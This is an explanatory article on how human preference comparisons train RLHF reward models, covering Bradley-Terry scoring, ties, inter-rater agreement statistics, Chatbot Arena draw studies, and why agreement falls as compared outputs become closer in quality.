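# Ties and rater disagreement when compared AI outputs are close in quality

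## How comparisons of outputs become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to score outputs, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that score well. Developers use RLHF for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful or a summary is faithful. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of several stages in finishing a language model, alongside fine-tuning on written examples and, where a program can check an answer, rewarding the model for passing the check.

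In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips in which a simulated robot moved or a program played an Atari game. The contractors said which clip was better. A *reward model*, which gives any behavior or output a numerical score, learned to predict their choices, and the robot or game-playing program trained on its scores. Language model developers later used the same method with text instead of clips.

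### One pair, from prompt to trained policy

The *policy* is the model being trained, and a *rater* (often called an annotator or labeler in papers) is a person who compares its outputs. A *preference pair* is two outputs for the same prompt, with a label showing which one a rater preferred.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained to summarize Reddit posts, and includes a pair of summaries that shows how much can depend on one label. In the post, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, her future mother-in-law is coming along, and her bridal party is hard to get together. A language model that had so far learned only from human-written summaries produced two different summaries of the post, which is possible because such a model picks each word partly at random. In summary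 A, the woman has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. In summary B, she expects to burst into tears and offend her mother-in-law. Summary A covers more of the post but gives her a doubt she never states, while B is accurate but misses most of the story. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair from ten hard ones to show the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, so it isn't typical.

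Other developers set up the comparison differently. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, had raters at Meta write the prompts, and took the two outputs from different variants of the model to make them more varied. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They showed raters four to nine outputs at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four outputs gives six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

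Developers then use the labels to train a reward model. They usually start with a language model and replace its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next word, with one that gives a single number. That number is the model's score for one output to a given prompt. Training adjusts the model until the preferred output in a pair tends to score higher than the rejected one.

Next the policy trains against the reward model. It writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The method is affordable because no rater takes part in this stage. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons and then ran a million rounds of writing and scoring. They also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from its starting point. The penalty discourages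 the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

A reward model is reliable only near its training data. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies more and more strongly against an early reward model, raters at first liked the summaries better and then liked them less, until high scores went with summaries that raters disliked. Developers therefore ask raters to compare outputs from the improved policy. Touvron and colleagues collected preferences in weekly batches and thought it important to gather new pairs from the latest model before each round of tuning, since the reward model's accuracy can otherwise fall quickly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same weekly schedule at Anthropic.

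It is less certain how much the repetition itself contributes. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters clearly preferred a model trained on fresh pairs to one trained on a fixed dataset, but the preferred model also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Not everyone repeats the full loop. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT came from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), an experimental study of repeated rounds, uses a larger reward model in place of human raters, which makes the rounds cheap to run but leaves out human disagreement.

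### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge between them is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that every output has an underlying score *r*, and that the probability of a rater preferring output A to output B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

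Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second form, which contains the scores only as a difference, $r_A - r_B$. This difference is the *quality gap*. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the preference probabilities. They are the same for two very poor outputs with scores of −3 and −3.2 as for two excellent ones with scores of 5.2 and 5.

To fit the reward model, developers minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores predict the labels. For a pair in which the rater preferred output *w* and rejected output *l*, the loss is

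$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where σ is the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ from the formula above. The loss is thus the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made.

| Quality gap | Probability that a rater prefers the better output | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
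| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

When two outputs' scores differ by 2, a label favoring the lower-scored output is unlikely, and training on it changes the scores considerably. When the scores differ by only 0.2, the two possible labels are almost equally likely and produce almost the same loss, so a single label carries little information about which output is better. Stiennon and colleagues discarded human-written summaries outside a set length range and later found that their reward model scored these more than 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.62 probability that the higher-scored output is preferred.

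If all seven answers for the wedding-dress pair enter the training data, four push the score of A up relative to B and three push it down. The total loss for the pair is smallest where the formula gives A a probability of 4/7, or 0.57, which means a score gap of about 0.29. But Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair. With a single label, the pair's loss keeps falling as the gap widens in favor of the chosen output, no matter how wide it already is. The rest of the data, where other raters weighed accuracy against coverage in their own ways, keeps the scores from drifting that far apart.

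The formula is a convenient approximation of how people choose. It implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the gap in quality between two outputs is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The basic formula also doesn't allow for ties, though extended versions do.

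Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO uses the same preference pairs and the same loss, but replaces the reward model's score with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. Minimizing the loss trains the policy directly, raising the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

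### Ties, agreement and accuracy

A *tie* is a rater's answer that neither output is better. Christiano and colleagues gave raters a button for ties and counted each tie as half a vote for each clip. They also let raters mark two clips as impossible to compare, and discarded those comparisons. A *close pair* is a pair of outputs with a small gap in quality, whatever answers the rater could give. Researchers can't observe this gap directly, so they infer it from split votes, a reward model's scores, or *preference strength*, which is how much better a rater says the preferred output is. Touvron and colleagues asked raters for preference strength on four levels: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. Raters had to choose an output even at the lowest level, so the data contain many close pairs but no ties.

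The *agreement rate* is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same answer. Raters for Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time, and those who labeled the training data for Stiennon and colleagues agreed 72%. With more than two raters, researchers commonly average over every possible pairing of raters. The seven people who judged the wedding-dress summaries form 21 pairings, and nine of these agree, for a rate of 43%. Published rates also depend on which comparisons researchers leave out. When Stiennon and colleagues checked raters' answers against their own, they excluded every comparison on which either side was indifferent, which probably removed some of the closest pairs.

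Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way choices, which makes 72% less impressive than it sounds. *Chance-corrected agreement* takes this into account. The usual statistic is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give an example in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal and agree on 17. With chance agreement set at 0.5, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so their agreement rate of 0.85 gives a kappa of 0.70. The 72.6% agreement rate among the InstructGPT raters gives a kappa of 0.45 under the same assumption.

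Versions of kappa differ in how they define chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, the best known, estimates it from how often each rater gives each answer. If both raters pick the left-hand output about half the time, as they should when the developer shuffles the order, Cohen's kappa and the coin-toss version give the same result. Adding a tie button lowers chance agreement to one third if all three answers are equally likely. A raw agreement rate of 60% then gives the same kappa (0.40) as 70% on a forced choice, so raw rates from projects with and without ties are not comparable.

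*Reward model accuracy* is the share of test pairs not used in training on which the reward model gives the higher score to the output the rater preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A score difference of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a difference of 3. Because the labels come from human raters, accuracy should be compared with how often raters agree with each other. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on raters whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% on other raters, while the raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The models' accuracy was therefore close to how well one rater predicts another.

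### What the next round of pairs looks like

All of these measures depend on which pairs the raters see, and those pairs change as the loop repeats. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons, each between two summaries from an early supervised model or between one of its summaries and the one written by the post's author. By the final version, the training data also included 8,665 comparisons between two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on two varied samples from a single such policy, versus about 80% when comparing a supervised model's summary with a human one. These figures don't separate two causes, since the harder pairs came both from a better-trained model and from a single source, but a developer who samples twice from the latest policy faces both.

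Each successful round of training leaves raters with outputs that are harder to tell apart. Suppose an early policy produces two outputs with scores of 0 and 2, and a later policy produces two with scores of 4 and 4.2. Both new outputs are far better than either old one, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater picks the better of the two has fallen from 0.88 to 0.55. The developer cannot just keep using the old, easier pairs, because a reward model that is never trained on the current policy's outputs becomes less accurate on them.

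## What the record shows as outputs improve

Touvron and colleagues, who developed Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, collected raters' comparisons in 14 weekly batches while the model improved. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, out of 1,418,091 in total. Raters marked the strength of each preference on a four-level scale. Over the batches, the share of choices at the lowest level, "negligibly better or unsure", grew, and the share at the highest, "significantly better", shrank. The researchers describe the growth as dramatic and explain that better versions of the model gave raters two outputs of equally high quality to choose from.

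In the safety part of the data, raters preferred a safe output to an unsafe one in 18% of pairs. Both outputs were safe in 47% of pairs, and both were unsafe in 35%. When a model stops producing unsafe outputs, more pairs contain two safe ones, so raters have fewer obvious choices and must decide on finer points.

### What else changed at Meta

Later batches had different prompts as well as better outputs. Meta asked raters to begin with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. Touvron and colleagues used a reward model to score outputs for prompts from each batch, and the scores fell over time, which suggests that the prompts became harder.

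Falling scores are evidence against the idea that raters were choosing between two excellent outputs. Some late pairs may have been close because both outputs fell short in the same way. Raters could also choose the lowest level of the scale either because the outputs were nearly equal or because the question was too hard for them to judge, and the rating doesn't distinguish between the two.

The raters changed too, as Meta brought in more people over time and those who stayed became more familiar with the task. Either change could affect how often raters use each level of the scale, even if the outputs stayed the same. The outputs also grew longer, from an average of 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 259 in the last, which gave raters more text to compare.

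Meta also changed how it made the pairs. It varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. To make sure that a new version was no worse than the previous one, it sampled from both in the next round. Later raters therefore compared successive versions of one model, which may be closer to each other than early variants were, whatever their overall quality.

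All of this happened at the same time, so the chart can't show how much of the growth in close ratings came from better outputs. To find that out, a developer would need the same raters to compare outputs from every version of the model on a fixed set of prompts.

### Agreement between raters

Touvron and colleagues report that raters agreed more often on pairs with a clear difference than on similar ones. Close ratings alone don't show disagreement, since two raters can both find a pair nearly equal. In the final evaluation of Llama 2, three raters compared its output with one from another company's model for each of more than 4,000 prompts. They used a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

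The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and gives partial credit when raters choose nearby points on the scale. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the models compared. Agreement was lower when the models were evenly matched, as with the largest Llama 2 and ChatGPT, where Llama 2 won 36% of the time, lost 32.5% and tied 31.5%. It was higher when one model usually won, as when a mid-sized Llama 2 beat the open model Falcon more than 75% of the time.

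An even match between two models doesn't lower agreement by itself. If each model were clearly better on half the prompts, raters would agree about almost every pair. The lower AC2 therefore suggests that many of the individual outputs were close, or that raters valued different things in them. These results come from one evaluation, so they avoid the gradual changes that affect the weekly batches. But Meta allowed outputs of up to 2,000 tokens in comparisons with ChatGPT and only 1,000 in comparisons with open models, so the outputs from the evenly matched models may also have been longer and harder to judge.

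The summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues shows the same pattern. The researchers agreed 65% of the time when comparing two samples from one policy, and 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human one. Correcting for chance makes the difference look larger. If chance agreement is one half, the kappas are 0.30 and 0.60.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found a similar pattern in a much harder task. They hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to judge long research reports that AI systems had written to answer computer science questions. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading reports from three of six systems and giving them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each set of reports, and the researchers turned the medals into 600 pairwise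 comparisons.

Across all six systems, the experts agreed on 55.0% of comparisons. The rate depended on which systems the researchers included:

| Systems compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Two of the best systems | 55.3% |
| Three of the best systems | 57.0% |
| All six systems | 55.0% |
| One high-, one middle- and one low-ranked system | 64.1% |
| One high-ranked and one low-ranked system | 73.1% |

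Chance agreement is one third because ties were allowed. On that basis, the highest and lowest two-system agreement rates in the table correspond to kappas of about 0.60 and 0.33, close to the two values for summaries.

Some of the higher agreement follows from how Hwang and colleagues chose the high- and low-ranked systems. They used the experts' own preferences, and systems end up far apart in such a ranking partly because experts agreed about them. Also, if the six systems appeared equally often, each two-system rate rests on only about 40 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

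Ties had a large effect on the overall agreement rate. When the researchers counted a tie from one expert and a winner from the other as a disagreement, the experts agreed in 55.0% of comparisons. When they counted these cases more leniently, agreement rose to 82.9%. They describe the lenient rule as half credit, but half credit for every disagreement would raise the rate to only 77.5%, so the published figure fits full credit better. If these cases did get full credit, one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner in about 28% of comparisons, and the experts chose opposite winners in only 17%. Much of the disagreement would then be about whether a difference was big enough to matter.

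Raters also disagree when they score outputs one at a time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) wrote 90 instructions about Korean culture and collected answers from 31 models, from 1.3 billion to more than 100 billion parameters. Two of 15 raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a reference answer and a scoring guide. The two scores were identical or one point apart in 83.85% of cases.

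A one-point difference in scoring is enough to reverse the order of two similar answers, though it rarely matters when one answer deserves a 5 and the other a 1. The overall agreement figure also pools weak and strong models, so it doesn't show whether agreement falls as answers improve. When Son and colleagues later built preference pairs from these scores, they dropped answers on which the raters differed by more than one point, and avoided close pairs by matching an answer that scored above 3 with one that scored 2 or less.

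### Draws on Chatbot Arena

The largest public collections of human comparisons come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read outputs from two anonymous models, and vote for a winner or call a draw. Almost every pair of outputs gets only one vote, so researchers can't use the data to measure how often raters agree about the same pair. The data can still be used to study when people call draws, a question on which two studies reach seemingly opposite conclusions.

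Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied pairs of models with at least 200 votes that named a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4% of all votes. It was 21.1% among closely matched pairs, where the stronger model took no more than 60% of the votes that named a winner. Across all pairs, the tie rate tended to be lower when the stronger model's lead in those votes was larger (correlation of −0.575).

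Lee found that all the pairs of models that looked close after their first 50 votes were still close after 200. Their early closeness is therefore unlikely to have been just chance.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, instead found that closeness between models is a very weak predictor of draws. They sorted 106,000 votes on 55 text models by the difference between the two models' ratings. Draws were about equally common at almost every rating difference, except in the tenth of votes with the largest differences, where they were 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely as usual.

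The questions mattered more. Tang and colleagues took 3,000 of the votes and had the AI model GPT-4.1 rate each question's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Votes on questions rated 0 for difficulty were 1.37 times as likely as usual to be draws, and votes on those rated 0 for subjectivity were 1.35 times as likely. If 35% of all votes are draws, that means about 48% for the easiest questions. This is probably because most models can answer a very easy question, and good models give the same answer when only one is correct. Draws were about as common as usual in the middle of both scales and less common on the most subjective questions.

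Rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, treat a draw as a sign of equal skill and move the two ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues also switched off these updates in four rating systems and used the ratings to predict later votes, including draws. This improved accuracy by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the system. For Elo on a set of votes about search tools, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. The result shows that the usual updates treat a draw as stronger evidence of equal skill than it is, though draws may still contain some information about how close two models are.

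### Why the two studies differ

The conflict could arise because the studies differ in what they count as a draw, whether they compare votes or pairs of models, and which pairs they include.

Chatbot Arena has offered two kinds of draw, one for answers that are equally good and one for answers that are both bad. Tang and colleagues sort all votes into wins, losses and draws, and put draws at roughly 30% to 40% in each of their datasets. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found ties in 35% of votes comparing unrelated models in a log of 1.8 million Arena votes. Lee's median tie rate of 11.4% is lower than these figures. Lee does not say whether the tie rates include "both bad" votes, but excluding them would help explain the difference.

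A different definition of a draw could explain why one study has so many more draws than the other, but it is less clear that it explains the different patterns. If "both bad" votes were obscuring a link between closeness and draws, we would expect many draws on the hardest questions, where both models are likely to fail. Tang and colleagues found no significant increase in draws on those questions.

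The unit of analysis explains part of the contrast. Lee gives each pair of models one tie rate, averaged over at least 200 votes. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts and voters, so a correlation across pairs can be strong even when closeness is a weak predictor of any single vote. But averaging doesn't explain why the tie rate almost doubles for closely matched models in one study and hardly changes in the other, because both figures are averages over many votes.

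Pair selection has a larger effect. In the median pair that Lee studied, the stronger model won 82% of the votes that weren't ties. The models that Tang and colleagues studied were much closer in strength. In their text data, they used ratings to predict the winner and were right only about 61% of the time, excluding draws. If the ratings are roughly accurate, the favorite in a typical vote had about a 61% chance of winning, so most of these votes were between models that Lee would count as closely matched, or nearly so.

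A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. Davidson's model, which Bakshi and colleagues use, extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

Here *d* is the difference between the two models' scores, and ν sets how common ties are in general. A larger difference makes a tie less likely, but small differences have little effect. The table shows what the formula predicts when evenly matched models tie in 35% or 21% of votes.

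| Split of the votes for a winner | Ties, starting from 35% | Ties, starting from 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 35% | 21% |
| 61 to 39 | 34% | 21% |
| 82 to 18 | 29% | 17% |
| 94 to 6 | 20% | 11% |

The predicted tie rate falls by less than one percentage point between an even match and a 61-to-39 split. The tie rate in Tang and colleagues' data should therefore be almost flat, even if people do call more ties when models are close.

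But the formula doesn't fully account for Lee's result. Starting from 21%, it predicts a tie rate of 17% when the stronger model wins 82% of the non-tie votes, and a rate near 11% only for much more one-sided pairs. The steeper fall may be partly chance, since Lee's main analysis has only 34 pairs of models, six of them closely matched. The tie analysis also seems to cover a somewhat different set of pairs, because its tenth-percentile lead is 13.3 percentage points above an even split, compared with 8.2 in the main analysis.

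The two studies can therefore both be right. Closeness between models has a small effect on ties, which shows up when the data include very uneven matches. But a rating summarizes a model's performance over all kinds of prompts, while a voter sees two outputs for one prompt. The voter may see the same correct answer from two unequal models if the question is easy, or very different answers from two equal models if it is hard. A developer who wants to predict ties will probably learn at least as much from the prompt as from the models' ratings.

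### Ties between related models

Developers usually compare outputs from one policy or from successive versions of it, whereas most Arena votes are between unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues looked specifically at related models. Their main dataset covers 129 models and runs from April 2023 to August 2024. It includes 17 pairs of versions of the same model and 49 pairs of different sizes from one generation, such as Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B.

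Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between model versions, 43% between model sizes, and 35% between unrelated models. Related models often have similar scores, which could explain the difference, so the researchers grouped pairs by how close their scores were. Different sizes tied more often than unrelated models in every group, and different versions did so in three of the four groups that included them. Something other than similar overall quality must also produce ties.

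Similar wording may be one cause of ties. Pairs of models whose answers used more similar words also had more ties, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.43. This doesn't prove that similar wording causes ties, because related models also share training data and methods. Similar wording could also help explain Lee's steep fall in tie rates, if many of the closely matched pairs there were related models.

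When voters chose a winner between related models, their choices were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes with a winner, compared with the 60.3% implied by the two models' results against other models. Bakshi and colleagues describe this with a multiplier on the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. With ties left out, the multiplier was 1.37 between versions of a model and 1.26 between sizes, where 1 means the ordinary formula is correct. At 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

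A likely explanation is that two similar outputs differ in only a few details. If those details don't matter, the voter calls a tie. If one does matter, such as a mistake in one answer, the outputs differ in quality despite being similar, and the choice is easy because there is little else to weigh against it. Two very different outputs of about equal quality have many strengths and weaknesses, which voters may weigh differently.

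For versions of the same model, the size of the effect depends on how the researchers handle ties. The multiplier was 1.21 when they kept every tie and 1.43 when they kept only ordinary ties. For different model sizes, it was about 1.25 either way. A set of 135,634 votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction with smaller multipliers, but there were too few votes to be conclusive.

It is also unclear whether the effect extends to two samples from a single policy, the kind of pair that developers often use for training. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 177,467 of the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. The multiplier for such pairs was 1.17 in the full data but 1.02, or almost no effect, in the training data alone. Choices were also less one-sided when the summaries were more similar, which is the opposite of the pattern on Chatbot Arena. The researchers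 call the test inconclusive.

The raters in that project also stated their confidence in each choice. When both summaries came from the same policy, raters were less confident than the estimated difference in quality would predict. For such pairs, there is better evidence that raters find the choice difficult than that similarity makes their choices more decisive.

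## Why closer outputs lower agreement even when raters stay the same

At Meta, outputs improved while prompts got harder, texts got longer and new raters joined, so we can't tell from the record how much closeness alone lowers agreement. We can calculate the effect with the Bradley-Terry model, in which raters agree less often as outputs get closer in quality, even if the raters' skill, care and taste stay the same.

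### Two raters and one pair

Suppose that any rater prefers the better output in a pair with probability *p*, and that raters answer independently. Two raters both choose the better output with probability $p^2$ and both choose the worse one with probability $(1-p)^2$, so their agreement rate is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A quality gap of 2 gives a *p* of 0.88. Two raters then agree 79% of the time, almost always because both choose the better output. A gap of 0.2 gives a *p* of 0.55, and the raters agree only 50% of the time. Both choose the better output in 30% of cases and the worse one in 20%.

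The same probability limits a reward model's measured accuracy. A reward model always picks the same output from a given pair. It matches a new rater's label with probability *p* if it picks the better output and 1 − *p* if it picks the other. Even a reward model that scored every output's true quality exactly could not match the labels more often than the larger of these two numbers. The *accuracy ceiling* of a test set is the average of this limit over its pairs.

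| Quality gap | Accuracy ceiling | Two raters agree | Majority of five raters picks the better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 99% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 59% |

The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because agreement compares two noisy answers, while a perfect reward model adds no noise of its own. If δ is the distance between *p* and one half, the ceiling is ½ + δ and the agreement rate is ½ + 2δ². When δ is small, δ² is much smaller, so agreement gets close to 50% while the ceiling is still clearly above it. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) similarly argues that, for graded scores, agreement between two human graders generally understates how well a program could do, and that the shortfall grows with the graders' errors.

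Researchers can also run the calculation backward, from agreement to *p*. *TripScore* (2025), which is about AI travel planning, does this for a task with three possible answers. From an agreement rate of 71.7%, it infers that a typical rater gives the correct answer 83.9% of the time. For two answers, the formula is

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

This assumes that every pair is equally hard. If a dataset mixes easy and hard pairs, the formula overstates the ceiling. In the extreme case, where every pair is either obvious or a coin toss, the ceiling equals the agreement rate. The InstructGPT raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling is between 73% and 84%. The reward models' accuracy of 72.4% on raters they had trained on could therefore be anywhere from almost at the ceiling to about 11 percentage points below it.

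### Two batches from the same raters

Suppose a developer collects an early batch in which half the pairs have a gap of 2, 30% have a gap of 1, and 20% have a gap of 0.2. After the policy improves, only 10% of pairs in a later batch have a gap of 2, and 60% have a gap of 0.2. The same people rate both batches in the same way.

| | Early batch | Later batch |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a gap of 2 | 50% | 10% |
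| Pairs with a gap of 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Pairs with a gap of 0.2 | 20% | 60% |
| Agreement rate | 68% | 56% |
| Kappa, with chance agreement at one half | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy ceiling | 77% | 64% |

Each result is a weighted average. For the early batch, the agreement rate is 0.5 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.68.

Someone who saw only the agreement rates might decide that the raters had become careless and replace them. Kappa wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for how close the pairs are. A perfect reward model's measured accuracy would also fall 13 points between the batches.

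Real differences in agreement can be about this large. If all the pairs of each kind were equally hard, the summarization researchers' agreement rates of 80% for summaries from different sources and 65% for two from the same policy would correspond to gaps of about 2.1 and 1.2.

### Restriction of range

Statisticians call this effect *restriction of range*. Two bathroom scales that are each off by up to a kilogram will always show that an adult weighs more than a toddler, but they may rank two adults of nearly equal weight differently. The scales are equally accurate in both cases, but the difference between the two adults can be smaller than the scales' error.

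Ratings also become less reliable when outputs are closer in quality, even if raters' errors stay the same size. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from rater error. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses this definition to calculate how closely an ideal model could match people's average ratings. If real differences have a variance of 4 and a single rater's errors have a variance of 1, the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. If the items become more alike and the real variance falls to 0.25 while the error variance stays at 1, the reliability falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

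Reliability therefore depends on the items being compared as well as on the raters. We learn little about a group of raters from a 73% agreement rate unless we also know what they compared.

The choice of items also affects how well an automatic scorer seems to do. Hwang and colleagues had a language model score the same reports their experts had compared, and checked how often its scores matched the experts' choices. The match rate was 83.7% when the reports came from a high- and a low-ranked system, but 43.4% when they came from two of the best. The experts had also agreed with each other much more often on the first pair. The match rates probably rest on few comparisons, but a 40-point difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

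### Two strong outputs can still be far apart

These formulas don't depend on how good the outputs are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives an example in which a model's outputs for one prompt have normally distributed scores. The share of labels that favor the better output then depends on the spread of the scores and on how well raters can tell outputs apart.

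A policy could therefore improve a lot without lowering agreement, as long as its outputs for each prompt still differed in quality as much as before. Two answers to a medical question may both be clear, thorough and well organized, but if one recommends a dangerous dose and the raters notice, nearly all of them will choose the other.

Raters agree less when improvement makes the outputs more alike in quality, as is likely when quality has an upper limit. Once a policy nearly always gets the facts right and follows the instructions, its outputs rarely differ in those respects, and raters have to choose based on tone, length or level of detail.

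The size of the gap also matters only in relation to the raters' errors. In the derivation that Sun and colleagues give for the Bradley-Terry formula, each rater sees an output's true score plus a personal error and picks the output that seems better. The errors have a fixed typical size, which sets the unit for the scores. To allow for more or less discerning raters, we can multiply the gap Δ by a sensitivity β:

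$$p = \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

At a quality gap of 0.2, raters with a sensitivity of 5 would choose the better output 73% of the time, compared with 55% for raters with a sensitivity of 1. More time, better tools or more expertise could therefore make up for a smaller gap by making raters more sensitive.

Sensitivity can vary widely between people. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap in every trial. Sensitivity ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, which means that at a gap of one step, the least sensitive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Judging angles is much simpler than judging text, so the result shows only that a comparison that is clear to one person can be close for another.

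Sensitivity can also fall as a policy improves, for example because its outputs become longer or more technical, and agreement then falls even if the gap in quality stays the same. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A gap of 0.2 with a sensitivity of 1 gives the same 55% as a gap of 2 with a sensitivity of 0.1. Labels depend only on the product of the two, so a developer can't tell these cases apart from labels alone, however many they collect.

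### How many judgments a close comparison takes

When two options are close, a few votes won't reliably show which is better. After *n* independent judgments, the observed win rate typically differs from the true one by about 0.5/√*n*. Lee uses a standard formula for the number of judgments needed to detect a real difference:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the distance of the true win rate from one half. The constant 2.63 comes from the convention of allowing a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and requiring a 90% chance of detecting a real one.

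In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of its comparisons with another. That is 0.06 away from an even split, so the test needs about 731 judgments. At 55%, it needs 1,051. Halving the distance from an even split quadruples the number of judgments needed. Lee leaves out ties, which would raise these numbers.

Lee applies the rule to two models compared over many prompts, but it works equally well for many raters judging one pair of outputs. A pair with a gap of 2 needs about 18 judgments, a gap of 1 about 49, and a gap of 0.2 about 1,060. Nobody collects a thousand labels for one pair, and training a reward model doesn't require it, since the model learns from many pairs at once. The number of judgments matters more when a developer wants to know whether a new policy is better than the last one. If the two are close, a few hundred judgments may well miss a real difference, and Lee warns against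 taking such a result as evidence that the models are equal.

Close matches are common even when people have objective evidence to judge by. In BigCodeArena, people compare AI-written programs after running them. Lee found that votes for 41% of 66 pairs of models were within 10 percentage points of an even split. Some pairs had as few as 10 votes, so the exact share is uncertain.

Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. If the estimate is 0.05 or less, the developer can switch to a more focused set of prompts or report that the study was too small to determine which model is better. But a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. A 56% win rate in 50 judgments has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The true rate could be 70%, which would take only 66 judgments to detect, or it could be below 50%, which would mean the other model is better.

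### Why close pairs are both informative and uninformative

This seems to contradict a standard result in statistics. *Fisher information* measures how precisely we can estimate an unknown number from data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one label provides *p*(1 − *p*) of information about the gap, which is largest when the raters are evenly split. A label on a pair with a gap of 0.2 provides 2.4 times as much information as one on a pair with a gap of 2.

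*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses chess to explain why a lopsided comparison gives little information about the size of the difference. A world champion will beat a beginner whether the gap in skill is large or enormous. It is still much easier to find the better output in a lopsided pair, which takes 18 judgments, than in a close one, which takes about 1,060.

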